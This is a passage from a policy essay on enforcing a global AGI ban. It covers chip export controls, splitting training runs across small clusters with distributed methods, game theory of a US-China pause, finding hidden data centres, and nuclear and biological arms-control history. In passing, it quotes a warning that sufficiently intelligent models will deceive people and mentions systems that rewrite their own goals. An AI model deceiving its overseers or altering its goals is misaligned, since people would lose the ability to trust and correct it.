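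The evidence that chips are still holding China back is stronger. Qian argues in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that the supply of advanced chips and memory remains the binding constraint, and that neither cheap electricity nor a large pool of engineers can replace them. The shortage also makes it harder to hire researchers. Of 100 leading researchers of Chinese origin who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 still did in 2025. Qian argues that they stay partly because Chinese labs lack the compute to try out new ideas, though those labs also pay about an eighth as much.

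Domestic chips have been slow to fill the gap. DeepSeek delayed a model in 2025 after failing to train it on Huawei's chips, according to Semafor's *DeepSeek delays new model over Huawei chip failure* (2025). The company has kept working with Huawei since. Paul Triolo, a consultant quoted in VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026), calls 2027 "a critical year" for finding out whether Chinese systems can sustain long training runs at close to Western performance.

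Both readings can be correct, since a shortage that slows a company down also gives it a reason to economise. But the controls probably didn't cause all the efficiency gains that people credit to them. American labs want cheaper training too, and Beijing was trying to build its own chip industry anyway. Tang and Tran see no sign that the offer of H200s changed that policy.

Some of the efficiency also depended on having a leader to copy. Z.ai missed its November 2026 target for releasing its next flagship model, GLM-5.5. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* cites a source who blames the delay partly on better safeguards against distillation at American labs. A worldwide ban would leave no leader to copy, so passing the frontier in secret would be harder than China's quick progress with limited compute suggests.

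### Could a company move abroad?

Companies already move their training when the rules change. After the United States restricted the H20 chip in April 2025, Alibaba and ByteDance trained more of their models in data centres leased in Southeast Asia, according to Techzine's *Chinese tech companies train AI models in foreign data centers*. When the November 2026 rule threatened that arrangement, Moonshot, the developer of the Kimi models, tried harder to rent chips in Europe. The Business Times' sources say Moonshot expects a year or more between major releases, instead of six months, if it loses all its overseas compute.

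An American lab that moved abroad to escape a domestic ban would be richer than Moonshot and could take its methods with it. It would still need chips, and the November rule shows how the US government could restrict its access to them abroad. The rule covers data centres anywhere in the world that use the controlled chips, and applies according to where the customer's ultimate parent company is headquartered. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) adds that it covers customers who train models on behalf of a restricted company. If a data centre refuses to provide information about its customers, the supplier is presumed to know of a prohibited use. Even chips already installed can need a new licence when their use changes.

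Congress could attach a training cap to chips in the same way. The law would have to prohibit the training run itself, whatever the customer's nationality, because a lab could otherwise avoid the cap by reincorporating in Abu Dhabi. The cap would also need a firm legal basis. The Commerce Department had previously supported a bill to give it authority over remote access, and WilmerHale notes that the new rule appears to expand the department's powers without such a bill. Tang and Tran warn that tighter rules could push customers towards non-American cloud companies. That would matter little while those companies depend on Nvidia's chips, but it would matter more if Huawei's became good enough for frontier training.

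The limits would be much easier to enforce against a large company than against a state. Anthropic has about 5,300 employees, hundreds of billions of dollars in compute contracts and investors who expect audited accounts. If it trained a forbidden model, it would eventually want to sell it, and customers would notice a sudden improvement. Its suppliers, lenders and landlords could face prosecution, so each would have a reason to check what it was doing. By contrast, a government running its own project controls the police and the tax office, and doesn't need customers.

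Many Chinese companies already avoid having Nvidia hardware on their books because they fear American sanctions, The Standard reports, even though the servers are openly available in Shenzhen. Some of them are looking for servers to rent instead. Fear of punishment may therefore change who owns the chips more than who uses them, unless inspectors can also find out who is renting.

### Splitting a run into smaller rentals

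A company that did not relocate might divide a prohibited training run among many rentals too small to attract attention. Members of a working group consulted by Tang and Tran thought that if developers could split a job across about ten clusters, the monitoring threshold might have to be ten times lower. Far more universities and start-ups would then be monitored. Cloud companies would also have to compare the timing, payments and ownership of different accounts, and so collect more data about customers who had done nothing wrong.

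Ansari points out that billing records don't combine usage across cloud providers, and that software gets worse at recognising training when the work is split among them. He cites a proposal for each provider to count a customer's chip-hours and raise a warning at set fractions of the legal limit, without looking at the customer's code or data. This would be cheap, but somebody would have to add up each customer's totals from every provider.

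The November rule deals with part of the problem by counting linked data centres together if they share computing resources or workloads. However, its threshold is far too high for a cap of 10^24 FLOP. A Chinese company can rent 750 H100s without triggering the rule, and at 40% utilisation those chips would reach 10^24 FLOP in 39 days. They would need more than ten years to reach 10^26 FLOP.

### Training one model at many sites

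Renting scattered chips is useful for a large run only if they can work on the same model. DiLoCo, a method from Google DeepMind, avoids the constant exchange of data that ordinary training needs. Each site trains its own copy of the model for many steps before it exchanges anything. The sites then combine their changes:

average change = average over all sites of (old shared weights − site's new weights)

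An optimiser updates the shared weights using the average of the sites' changes, and each site continues training from the updated weights. If the sites exchange data every 24 steps instead of every step, they send about a twenty-fourth as much.

The original method still made fast sites wait for slow ones. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush, Donchev and colleagues, 2026) describes a version that removes this wait. Each site sends a piece of its model to a central computer, which combines whatever arrives within a short window and gives more weight to sites that have processed more data. A site that fails can rejoin later.

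The team trained a model with 5 billion parameters on a trillion tokens twice, once in the ordinary way and once with eight separate groups of chips. Ordinary training produced average scores of 70.1 on text tests and 58.7 on image tests, compared with 69.8 and 58.8 for the separate groups. The new method needed about a hundredth of the bandwidth. It also matched ordinary training in a shorter run with 9 billion parameters. In a simulation of 1.2 million chips that each failed about once a year, the separate groups spent 88% of their time on useful work, compared with 58% for ordinary training. The real experiments used on the order of a thousand chips.

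These models are tiny by current standards. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter for each token, so the 5-billion-parameter run used about 3 × 10^22 FLOP, 1/17,000 of Grok 4's total. The models that start-ups have trained over the internet are of similar size. Larger distributed runs may well exist, but one would need more than 30 times the compute of Google's to reach MIRI's cap. Nothing in the results suggests that the method stops working at larger scales, though, and Douillard and colleagues found that its performance relative to ordinary training improves as models grow.

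Companies or smugglers could get round a limit on cluster size by linking small clusters. Five of the 16-H100 clusters that MIRI's draft treaty would leave unmonitored could together reach the cap of 10^24 FLOP in a year, while each looked legal on its own. The treaty could count linked clusters as one, as the American rule does with data centres, but inspectors would first have to discover the link.

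Closing one site wouldn't necessarily stop the run, because the method is designed to keep working if it loses a site. It also worked with two types of chip running at different speeds, so a developer could combine small batches of whatever chips smugglers had available.

Memory limits are harder to get round. Every site needs a full copy of the model, and standard training methods use about 16 bytes for each parameter. Sixteen H100s have 1.28 terabytes of memory, enough to train a model with at most 80 billion parameters. A model with 3 trillion parameters, the reported size of GLM-5.5, would need about 600 H100s at each site. Developers could instead divide the model between sites, but the parts would have to exchange data at every step. A smaller model trained on more data would still fit, and small models keep getting better.

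Pretraining, the phase these experiments cover, is also becoming a smaller share of AI companies' compute. Qian cites an estimate by the research firm SemiAnalysis that it will fall from 67% of OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined compute in early 2024 to 7% by late 2026, when post-training will take 55%. Much of post-training consists of running the model to generate answers, which separate sites can do with little communication.

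Barnett suggests several responses, including a strict limit on the memory of unmonitored clusters. Another is to lower the maximum size of these clusters, though this would make enforcement more intrusive. Internet providers could look for regular data transfers between sites, but competent developers might disguise them, and methods that send a hundredth as much data leave less traffic to detect. Intelligence agencies could also search directly for networks of unmonitored clusters.

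The limits would be much more likely to stop a frontier-sized run than a smaller one. To match Grok 4's training compute in a year, somebody would need about 2,500 clusters of 16 H100s, costing roughly $1.25 billion in 2025 prices, and would need every supplier, landlord and technician involved not to report them. A run of 10^24 FLOP would need only five of these clusters.

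## Could a government build AGI in secret or in open defiance?

If the United States or China openly defied a ban, nobody could stop it quickly without risking a war. Most other governments depend on imported chips, so they couldn't defy one for long. Building AGI in secret would be harder than building it openly. A government could probably hide a few thousand chips, but a project large enough to surpass today's best models would be difficult to conceal, at least until training takes much less computing power.

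### If one country stops alone

Every model at the frontier since 2023 has come from the United States, according to Epoch AI, so a halt in any other single country would hardly change the date of AGI. In 2025, Scher and colleagues estimated that the nearest Chinese company might catch up around six months after an American halt.

That is still a fair estimate of the gap. On Epoch AI's index, Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of 4 to 14. Inc. Russia reports that the American standards agency NIST put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind in April 2026. The gap is wider in some dangerous skills. The British and American governments' AI institutes tested whether models could exploit 41 known flaws in the Chrome browser. The leading American models took full control of the target in 20 cases and China's Kimi K3 in none, according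 to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. These comparisons don't include models the labs haven't released.

But catching up with the frontier is not the same as building AGI. If Chinese labs get many of their methods from American ones, they will slow down as they approach a frontier that has stopped moving. *Agreements Have a Clock*, by the economist Li Gan, models this with a leader and a follower:

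follower's progress = own research + δ × (leader's capability − follower's capability)

The last term, diffusion, is whatever the follower learns from the leader. In Gan's example, diffusion closes 10.6% of the gap each month and accounts for 81% of the follower's initial progress. It shrinks as the gap does, so a follower six months behind needs 12 months to catch up with a leader that has stopped. After that, the follower advances only through its own research, at 13% of the leader's full speed.

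The model covers progress from AI that can automate machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, a reasonable stand-in for AGI. At full speed, the leader would take 18 months. If the leader stops for good at the start, Gan's equations imply that the follower finishes after about 48 months. If the follower needs nothing from the leader, it finishes after 24. So an American halt would delay AGI by six months to two and a half years, depending on how much Chinese labs rely on American ideas.

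Nobody has measured that reliance. Gan derives the 81% from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, which judged that catching up would take about a year. The model also assumes that the follower's compute grows at the same rate whatever the leader does. A real halt might send American researchers abroad and free some chips for others, so the longer delay is probably optimistic.

The United States could also slow down without stopping. In the example, the leader can cut the share of its compute spent on capability research from 50% to 0.85% and still stay ahead until it finishes, which would take 47 months instead of 18. At 0.5%, the follower overtakes it after about 20 months. No government would knowingly accept such a small margin. Qian asked people in Washington how big a lead over China would make them comfortable with slowing down, and nobody had a clear answer. The policies she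 looked at implied that a larger lead is always better, which would mean that no lead is large enough to justify slowing down.

### When would both sides rather stop?

An agreement between the United States and China would remove each country's nearest competitor. Scher and colleagues thought that without global enforcement, the agreement would last only until the next country caught up, likely in a couple of years. The harder problem is that either country might gain by cheating.

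Gan's game shows why. A country's payoff is

chance of avoiding catastrophe × (value of surviving + share of control × value of control) − costs

Surviving is worth 1 and controlling the technology is worth 4. Countries that make the same choice share control equally, while a country that develops alone gets all of it. The chance of catastrophe is 10% if both pause, 20% if one develops and 40% if both do. Developing lowers a country's payoff by 0.8 and pausing lowers it by 0.2. The payoffs below list the United States first and China second.

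| | China pauses | China develops |
|---|---|---|
| **United States pauses** | 2.5, 2.5 | 0.6, 3.2 |
| **United States develops** | 3.2, 0.6 | 1.0, 1.0 |

The United States and China both prefer a joint pause to a race. But each gets more by developing AGI whatever the other does, so without some means of detecting cheating, they race.

The numbers are illustrative, so the next table applies the same formula to other beliefs leaders might hold.

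| What leaders believe | If the rival pauses: pause / develop | If the rival develops: pause / develop | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gan's example | 2.5 / 3.2 | 0.6 / 1.0 | Develop |
| AGI gives a decisive advantage (control is worth 10) | 5.2 / 8.0 | 0.6 / 2.8 | Develop |
| Disaster is likely (50% if one develops, 60% if both do) | 2.5 / 1.7 | 0.3 / 0.4 | Do what the rival does |
| Disaster is nearly certain (90% if anyone develops) | 2.5 / −0.3 | −0.1 / −0.5 | Pause |

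If a government believes that the first to build AGI would gain a decisive advantage, its gain from cheating (developing while the rival pauses) rises fourfold, from 0.7 to 2.8. According to an essay on Lawfare, coming second could mean annihilation if the winner's military dominance were unassailable. That would push the payoff for pausing alone far below 0.6.

Governments have more reason to pause if a disaster would spare nobody. With Gan's other numbers unchanged, a government prefers to match a rival's pause once it puts the risk from a single developer above 34%, or above 45% if control is worth 10. Between that threshold and near-certainty of disaster, each side would stop if it could be sure the other would too. AI Frontiers' *Avoiding an AI Arms Race with Assurance Technologies* calls this the assurance dilemma and quotes Vice President JD Vance, who said he didn't know whether the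 United States would pause, partly because China might not.

Only the leaders described in the last row of the table would stop without an agreement, and neither government has acted as if its leaders belong in that row. In September, President Trump told Nvidia's chief executive that the United States must beat China and that fears of an AI takeover were a hoax, according to Mint's *AI development pace debate grows*.

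### What has Beijing said?

China's foreign ministry reacted coolly when Anthropic's Dario Amodei called in September 2026 for slower AI development and Sam Altman and Elon Musk agreed. Its spokesperson, Guo Jiakun, warned against fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition, according to Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only disrupt process of global AI governance* (2026). Guo sounded more accommodating the next day, when he said that AI's speed makes it more important to strengthen safeguards "to prevent it from getting out of control" (Xinhua, *AI development, governance require practice of true multilateralism*, 2026). He wanted the United Nations to be the main channel and said that no single country or company could find effective solutions alone. He neither accepted nor ruled out a negotiated pause.

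An editorial in the *Global Times*, a state-backed newspaper, more bluntly described Amodei's essay as an attempt to hold back Chinese AI and preserve American dominance, as quoted by Mint. The suspicion has some basis, since Amodei writes that democracies should keep their lead over autocracies as large as possible. A Chinese official could reasonably read that as asking China to stay behind permanently.

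Chinese opinion isn't uniform, though. China Daily's *Superintelligence development* (2026), a commentary in another state-run paper, argues that countries with advanced AI have a greater obligation to prevent reckless development of superintelligence while there are no rules. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) quotes the computer scientist Andrew Yao warning that sufficiently intelligent models will deceive people. It also quotes Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, who told the UN Security Council that AI poses a risk of human extinction in both the short and the long term, and notes that he signed a call to pause giant AI experiments. MIRI campaigns for a halt and was looking for sympathetic voices, so these quotations don't show how common such views are.

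Other senior figures oppose a slowdown. Free Press Journal's *Chinese Leaders Reject Calls From Anthropic & OpenAI To Slow Down* reports that Gao Wen, who sits on China's national AI advisory committee, told a recent forum in Hong Kong that "development is paramount". Gong Ke, who heads a Chinese AI strategy institute, wanted evidence and market forces to set the pace, not powerful people with vested interests. But Gao would accept restrictions on systems that could exceed their design limits or rewrite their own goals, which are fairly close to the self-modifying AI that the American bill addresses. That overlap might be a better starting point for negotiations than a general pause.

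Formal talks between the US and China are at an early stage. After Xi Jinping and Trump met in Washington in September, the two governments announced a dialogue on AI risks and a system for notifying each other of incidents. Free Press Journal reports that the status of both is unclear, and that the officials expected to follow up apparently didn't meet at the APEC summit in November. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* describes a disagreement over the dialogue's purpose. Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official, wants it to produce some limits on China's AI development and modest ones on America's. The consultant Paul Triolo expects it to focus on crisis management rather than arms control.

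### Why a pause becomes harder to police

*Agreements Have a Clock* examines what happens if the two countries agree to stop and the follower then cheats. At the start of the pause, the follower would need 12 months of secret work to reach the level where the leader stopped, so the leader would have up to 12 months to notice and respond.

The pause stops research, but in the model both countries keep installing chips, and compute doubles every six months. Quadrupling compute doubles the speed of research. So although the visible gap between the countries doesn't change, a follower that waits a year before cheating needs only 8.6 months to catch up, and one that waits two years needs 5.7.

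Inspectors find evidence of cheating at an average rate of m times a month. The chance that they find it within a window of w months is

1 − e^(−mw)

If they catch the follower, the leader resumes development and both get the payoff of a race, 1.0. If they don't, the follower gets 3.2. Honest behaviour pays 2.5, so deterrence requires

m ≥ ln[(3.2 − 1.0) ÷ (2.5 − 1.0)] ÷ w = 0.383 ÷ w

With a 12-month window, a 32% chance of detection is enough. As the window shrinks, inspectors have to search harder to keep the same chance. Monitoring costs each country 27m, where m is the monthly detection rate, and neither will spend more than the 1.5 it gains from the pause. The shortest window they will monitor is therefore 6.9 months. The follower's window shrinks to that length 18.9 months into the pause, and after that monitoring would cost each country more than it gains.

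| Change to the example | Last month in which the pause is worth policing |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never worth policing |
| The leader needs two months to respond | 10.9 |
| Compute doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| The follower has as much compute as the leader | Never worth policing |
| Both do the same safety research, and inspectors verify it | 25.5 |

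Gan chose the value of control and the cost of monitoring for illustration, so the dates are not forecasts, and the table shows how much the answer depends on those two values. The example also assumes that merely passing the frozen frontier is decisive. With the same numbers, a leader that waits out a 36-month pause while the follower cheats from the first day would still reach top-expert AI first. Cheating is therefore worthwhile only if a temporary lead is useful in itself, for instance in a cyberattack.

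The shrinking window is a more reliable result than the dates. If compute stopped growing when the pause began, the follower would need at least 12 months no matter when it started cheating. MIRI's draft treaty would let its council limit chip production, and preserving those 12 months is a good reason to use that power.

A 32% chance of detection also seems far too low for a government that fears extinction, since about two attempts in three would succeed. To cut the success rate to 10%, inspectors would have to find evidence six times as often. In the example, this would cost each country more than three times what it gains from the pause.

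Fear of a disaster can weaken deterrence. When Gan assumes an 80% chance of catastrophe from a race and 2.3% from a completed pause, the leader would rather wait than restart the race after catching the follower cheating. The follower knows this, so no amount of inspection deters it. After about six months of safety research during the pause, a race becomes survivable enough that the leader's threat to restart it is believable. About four months after that, the growth of compute makes the pause too expensive to police.

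### What could reveal a hidden data centre?

In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) divide enforcement into three jobs: keeping declared chips from breaking the rules, keeping new chips from disappearing, and finding chips that are already hidden. They compared eight proposals and found that the third job gets too little attention. It is also the first to fail as the amount of compute needed for a violation falls. Inspectors can always switch off a declared site, and only a few factories make new chips, but hidden chips must be found before anyone can inspect them.

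Sales records and company documents help a good deal in tracing chips. Koopmanschap and Barten cite Epoch AI data that trace 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Of the rest, 1.12 million are in China and 3.36 million belong to a mixture of smaller companies and unknown owners. Further work could probably trace many of these, leaving roughly a million unaccounted for. A government that had all of those chips working at one site could complete a run of 10^27 FLOP in about a month. They are almost certainly scattered, but a treaty's first census would still have to find them.

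Inspectors can know who owns a chip without knowing where it is. The sites Epoch AI has located hold only 15% of the total, though it was looking for the largest ones.

Satellites are good at finding data centres down to about 10,000 H100-equivalents, which draw around 10 megawatts. A site that size needs large cooling equipment, which looks out of place on a fairly small building. A program that picks out data centres in satellite images found every test site above 10 megawatts and missed all four below it. At 1,000 H100-equivalents the cooling looks like a hospital's or a hotel's, and at 100 nothing stands out from the outside. The 10,000 figure rests on this one public analysis, and intelligence agencies may well do better.

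Electricity records become less useful for smaller data centres too. Between 335 and 1,325 data centres worldwide drew more than 10 megawatts in a 2023 estimate, which was probably an undercount. Between 10,000 and 30,000 drew more than 0.1 megawatts. Investigators could visit every site above 10 megawatts, but there are probably too many above 0.1 megawatts to visit them all.

All this assumes that nobody is trying to hide. Koopmanschap and Barten think deliberate concealment makes it impossible to rule out even sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents with full confidence, though hiding 100,000 would be difficult. A government could hide a site more easily than a company could, because it can close its airspace to surveillance aircraft and withhold its utilities' records. Outsiders would then depend mainly on satellites, spies and people willing to talk.

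If governments track every new chip, they need to search for hidden ones only once. Any chips they miss would age and break down without being replaced. The earlier a treaty is signed, the fewer chips there are to find and the less anyone can do with the ones it misses.

### What would a secret AGI project need?

Nobody knows how much compute AGI would take, so the estimates below are for three projects of known size. They assume that each project has a year to finish and uses H100s running at 40% utilisation, with about a kilowatt of power per chip. Chips are priced at about $31,000 each, the 2025 price.

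| | Match a run of 10^26 FLOP | Match a run of 10^27 FLOP | Do a run of 10^27 FLOP and all the research behind it | What might reveal it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100-equivalents | 8,000 | 80,000 | Up to 800,000 | Sales records that don't match declared stocks |
| Power | 8 MW | 80 MW | 800 MW | Cooling equipment, substations, power lines |
| Cost of the chips | $250 million | $2.5 billion | $25 billion | Suppliers' accounts, black-market prices |
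| Researchers | About 150 | A few hundred | About 1,000 | Experts who leave their jobs or stop publishing |

The third project is ten times the size of the second because final runs took only about a tenth of OpenAI's research spending. Final runs make up a larger share of operations than of spending, so 800,000 chips is a high estimate. The staff numbers are the roughest estimates. The smallest is the number of people David Luan would trust to build a frontier model. The largest is the 5,000 technical staff at the top AI companies divided among the five leading labs. DeepSeek, which according to Qian had only a twentieth of Anthropic's headcount at the end of 2025, shows that a small team can achieve a lot with known methods. None of the figures include builders, electricians and guards, any of whom might reveal the project.

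Money is the easiest part of an AGI project for a rich state to find and to hide. Even $25 billion is small next to a major power's defence budget, although a government that had to buy on the black market would pay several times as much.

Chips are a much tighter constraint. The first project would need less than 1% of China's roughly 2 million H100-equivalents, so foreign intelligence could easily miss it. The third would need 40%, and Chinese companies already complain of a shortage. If AGI requires a training run ten times larger than the third project's, and research compute grows in proportion, the project would need about 8 million H100-equivalents, or four times China's stock at the end of 2025. Whether a secret AGI project is feasible therefore depends mainly on how far away AGI is when the ban begins.

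It also depends on how long the ban has lasted. If the compute needed for a given result falls threefold a year, after two years the second project would need about 9,000 chips instead of 80,000, making it too small for satellites to find reliably.

China would have the same worry about the United States, with better reason. OpenAI alone holds nearly as many chips as the whole of China, and it already has the staff and methods. To cheat, the United States would need to hide a much smaller fraction of its chips than China would.

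### What if a country simply refuses?

A government might also reject the ban openly or withdraw from it. Scher and colleagues propose that a coalition offer reluctant countries security and access to AI for permitted uses. If that failed, the coalition would impose export controls, sanctions and visa bans, and would disrupt superintelligence projects if necessary.

Export controls should be enough to stop most countries. A state without its own chip industry could keep using the chips it has, but it couldn't replace them. Other governments could also restrict its use of foreign data centres with rules like the American one on remote access. The state could start from open-weight models, the best of which have trailed the closed frontier by only four months on average since January 2026, according to Epoch AI. But if the leading developers stopped releasing better ones, it would have to do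 the expensive research itself with a shrinking stock of chips.

The controls have so far left Chinese labs about half a year behind American ones. They would probably cause a longer delay if Chinese labs had no American leader to follow, but an embargo would also give China a strong reason to build its own chip industry faster.

If the United States refused to comply, other countries would in theory have a great deal of power over it. Its chips come from Taiwan, the machines that make them from the Netherlands, and much of their memory from South Korea. But all three countries rely on American military support, and American companies already own enough chips to continue AI research for years.

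Sanctions deter a country from developing AGI only if the penalty exceeds what the country expects to gain. In Gan's example, a country gains 0.7 by developing while its rival pauses, so a penalty of 0.8 would deter it. If leaders believe that AGI brings a decisive advantage, the penalty has to exceed 2.8. Sanctions that heavy on either superpower would badly damage the countries imposing them, and they might take years to have much effect, by which time the project could be finished.

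Sabotage can act faster, but it causes only a limited delay. The Stuxnet computer worm damaged Iranian centrifuges around 2010 but did not end Iran's nuclear programme. A government could repair a sabotaged data centre, and it would probably guard the next one better and tell outsiders less about it. It might also retaliate against the attacker's data centres, power grid or chip supply, and each side could then misjudge how far the other would go.

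A military strike could cause a longer delay because it would destroy chips that an embargoed country couldn't easily replace. It wouldn't destroy the researchers' knowledge or copies of the model stored elsewhere. It could also start a regional war if the target were a small state, or a nuclear war if the target were the United States or China.

A rough calculation shows how strong the case for a strike would have to be:

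risk removed = chance that the intelligence is right × chance that the project ends in catastrophe × share of that danger the strike removes

If these are 50%, 20% and 50%, the strike removes a 5% risk of catastrophe. If the strike also carries a 5% risk of nuclear war, and the attacker considers the two equally bad, the attacker gains nothing. Somebody who regards extinction as far worse than nuclear war would accept a greater risk of war. Somebody who puts the danger from the project at 1% would consider the strike insane, and the government under attack would almost certainly think the danger was that low, because otherwise it wouldn't be building AGI.

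The threat of a strike might be enough to persuade a weak state to give in. A nuclear power would find the threat hard to believe, because carrying it out would be reckless. A coalition facing a determined superpower would therefore have to rely mostly on export controls and negotiation, which might delay AGI by some years but couldn't guarantee that the superpower would stop.

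## What do past bans on technologies show?

Governments have restricted dangerous technologies many times, with mixed results. The bans that worked best covered things that few suppliers could make and that outsiders could detect. None of the five cases below shows a ban stopping a great power from building a weapon it badly wanted.

| Ban | How visible is cheating? | What does a cheat gain? | Who checks? | What happened? |
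|---|---|---|---|---|
| New nuclear-armed states (treaty in force since 1970) | Large plants are visible, hidden ones less so | Protection from invasion | International inspectors | Nine nuclear states today, far fewer than some feared |
| Biological weapons (in force since 1975) | Barely: the laboratories look like vaccine plants | A weapon of uncertain use | Nobody | A huge secret Soviet programme |
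| Ozone-depleting chemicals (agreed in 1987) | Very: the gases show up in air samples worldwide | Slightly cheaper foam and coolants | Governments' reports and air monitoring | Nearly 99% phased out |
| Cloned or gene-edited babies (national laws) | Hardly, until somebody announces a birth | Fame, perhaps a business | Medical regulators | No confirmed clones, three edited children |
| US exports of strong encryption (relaxed in 2000) | Hardly: anyone can copy software | Privacy and sales | Export licensing | The software spread anyway |

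### Did the nuclear treaty fail?

Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), states without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and to admit inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). In return, they can get help with civilian nuclear power. The treaty let the five states that had already tested a bomb keep their weapons.

Washington Free Beacon's *The Perils of Pausing AI*, published in August 2026, argues that a treaty on AI would fail as the similar Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty did, because four more countries have acquired the bomb: Israel, India, Pakistan and North Korea. The count is right, but it is little evidence of whether the treaty restrains its members. Israel, India and Pakistan never joined, and historians generally think Israel built its first weapons before 1970. North Korea joined but left three years before its first test in 2006. *Has the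 Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons?*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, notes that no country has built nuclear weapons while subject to the treaty and its inspections.

Defenders of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) usually start with a forecast of how many countries would have nuclear weapons. In *The President's News Conference*, Kennedy (1963) feared that the four nuclear powers of the time might become 10 by 1970 and 15 or 20 by 1975, and he spoke of as many as 25 during the 1970s. There are nine today. But Kennedy was arguing for a ban on nuclear tests, and he expected those numbers "unless we are successful". The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union signed a partial test ban that August. Because his forecast was a warning meant to win support for a test ban, the gap between 25 and nine probably exaggerates what the NPT achieved.

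Bleek (2017), in *When Did (and Didn't) States Proliferate?*, found that 31 countries had at least explored a nuclear weapons programme, 17 had launched one, and 10 had acquired deliverable weapons. So 14 countries considered a programme but never started one, while more than half of those that started succeeded. One of the 10, South Africa, later dismantled its bombs, and Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine gave up the Soviet weapons left on their territory. It seems to be much easier to dissuade a government from starting a programme than to stop it afterwards, which would make a ban on AGI less likely to work, since several companies are already trying to build it.

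The Free Beacon credits American power for the restraint. Most allies didn't build nuclear weapons because they expected the United States to defend them, and South Korea and Japan are reconsidering now that they are less sure of that. Levite, in *Never Say Never Again*, similarly attributes the lack of proliferation mainly to a political climate that the United States created. This argument is serious, but it doesn't show that the treaty was useless. American pressure and inspections probably worked better together, because the United States could act on what the inspectors found.

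Statistics can't fully separate the effect of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) from countries' existing lack of interest in the bomb, mainly because governments choose whether to join. A country that never wanted the bomb will readily sign, and then looks like a success for the treaty. CSIS's *Statistically Identifying the NPT's Effect on Nuclear Proliferation* reports that six of 13 quantitative studies linked the treaty to less proliferation, while seven found mixed results or no significant relationship.

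Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu compared members of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty with non-members that had been about equally likely to join. They estimated a 1.14% chance that a member would pursue nuclear weapons in a given year, against 6.65% for a non-member. But governments hide their nuclear ambitions, so researchers can't be sure the countries they matched were truly comparable. The treaty probably reduced the spread of nuclear weapons, but nobody can measure by how much.

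### What the inspectors missed

For the treaty's first two decades, the IAEA mostly checked the sites that governments had declared. Iraq was a member of the treaty, but in 1991 coalition forces there discovered a secret nuclear programme with a complete weapon design and about 36 kilograms of weapons-grade uranium, more than the 25 kilograms the IAEA counts as enough for a bomb. According to CSIS, Iraq may have been less than a year from its first test.

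The IAEA then began looking for hidden sites, to check that countries' declarations were complete as well as correct. In 1997 it approved an additional agreement with stronger inspection powers, and 133 countries have since concluded one. Inspectors still largely missed a Syrian reactor that Israel bombed in 2007. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) recounts that an Iranian opposition group, not the IAEA, exposed Iran's secret programme in 2002. Once the IAEA knew where to look, its inspectors described the programme in detail, and their reports led to UN sanctions and eventually to the 2015 nuclear deal. The United States left that deal in 2018 while Iran was still complying with it.

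Hidden sites would be the weak point of an AI treaty, as they were for nuclear inspections. Nuclear inspectors had 20 years to learn this, but inspectors under an AI treaty might have less than two years.

### The treaty never stopped the leaders

The NPT limited the number of states with nuclear weapons but didn't cap the size of their arsenals. *World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026) estimates that the nine nuclear states held 12,187 warheads in January 2026, and that military stockpiles had grown by about 130 warheads in a year. The last treaty limiting American and Russian arsenals expired in February. The NPT's review conference failed in May for the third time in a row, according to *UN nuclear nonproliferation talks fail after four weeks of negotiations* (Geo News, 2026).

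A direct copy of the NPT would therefore let the leading AI powers keep AGI and deny it to everyone else. That might make the world safer, but it wouldn't stop AGI. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their draft treaty differs from the NPT because it has to prevent a threat from existing. They cite the 1995 protocol on blinding laser weapons as a precedent for banning something new, since governments adopted it before such lasers were in wide use. But armies gave up very little by accepting that ban, because they had plenty of other ways to disable an enemy.

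The Baruch Plan of 1946 is a closer match in ambition. The United States proposed that an international body control the raw materials for nuclear weapons and run all dangerous nuclear work. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Several discuss why the plan failed, and one concludes that the Soviet Union saw it as a way to make American dominance permanent. Chinese state media now describe American calls to slow AI development in much the same terms.

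The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible later, when the United States and the Soviet Union were vulnerable to each other's nuclear weapons and both wanted to keep other countries from getting them. China's first nuclear test in 1964 surprised them both and gave them a reason to cooperate. A ban on frontier AI research would require the United States and China to restrict their own work, which is a much bigger sacrifice.

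Secrecy didn't preserve the American lead in nuclear weapons for long either. Soviet spies got into the Manhattan Project, and the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949, four years after the Americans. Toby Ord, one of the researchers in Hatz's review, expects AI secrets to leak at a similar rate even under wartime security.

### A ban with no inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1972, prohibits developing, producing and stockpiling biological weapons. The Soviet Union signed it and then expanded its programme, which eventually employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979, anthrax escaped from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. The government blamed contaminated meat, and outsiders couldn't prove otherwise for more than a decade. Defectors exposed the programme, and President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged it in 1992.

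Two features of this case are worrying for a ban on AI research. The first is that many people kept the secret, and no senior scientist defected until 1989. The second is that the Soviet leadership built biological weapons even though it knew that plague could spread across borders and infect its own side, partly because it assumed that the Americans were doing the same. Scher argues in *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* (2025) that superintelligence, unlike nuclear weapons, would destroy its builder too, so a government that understood this would gain nothing by cheating. The Soviet case suggests that such a government might cheat anyway.

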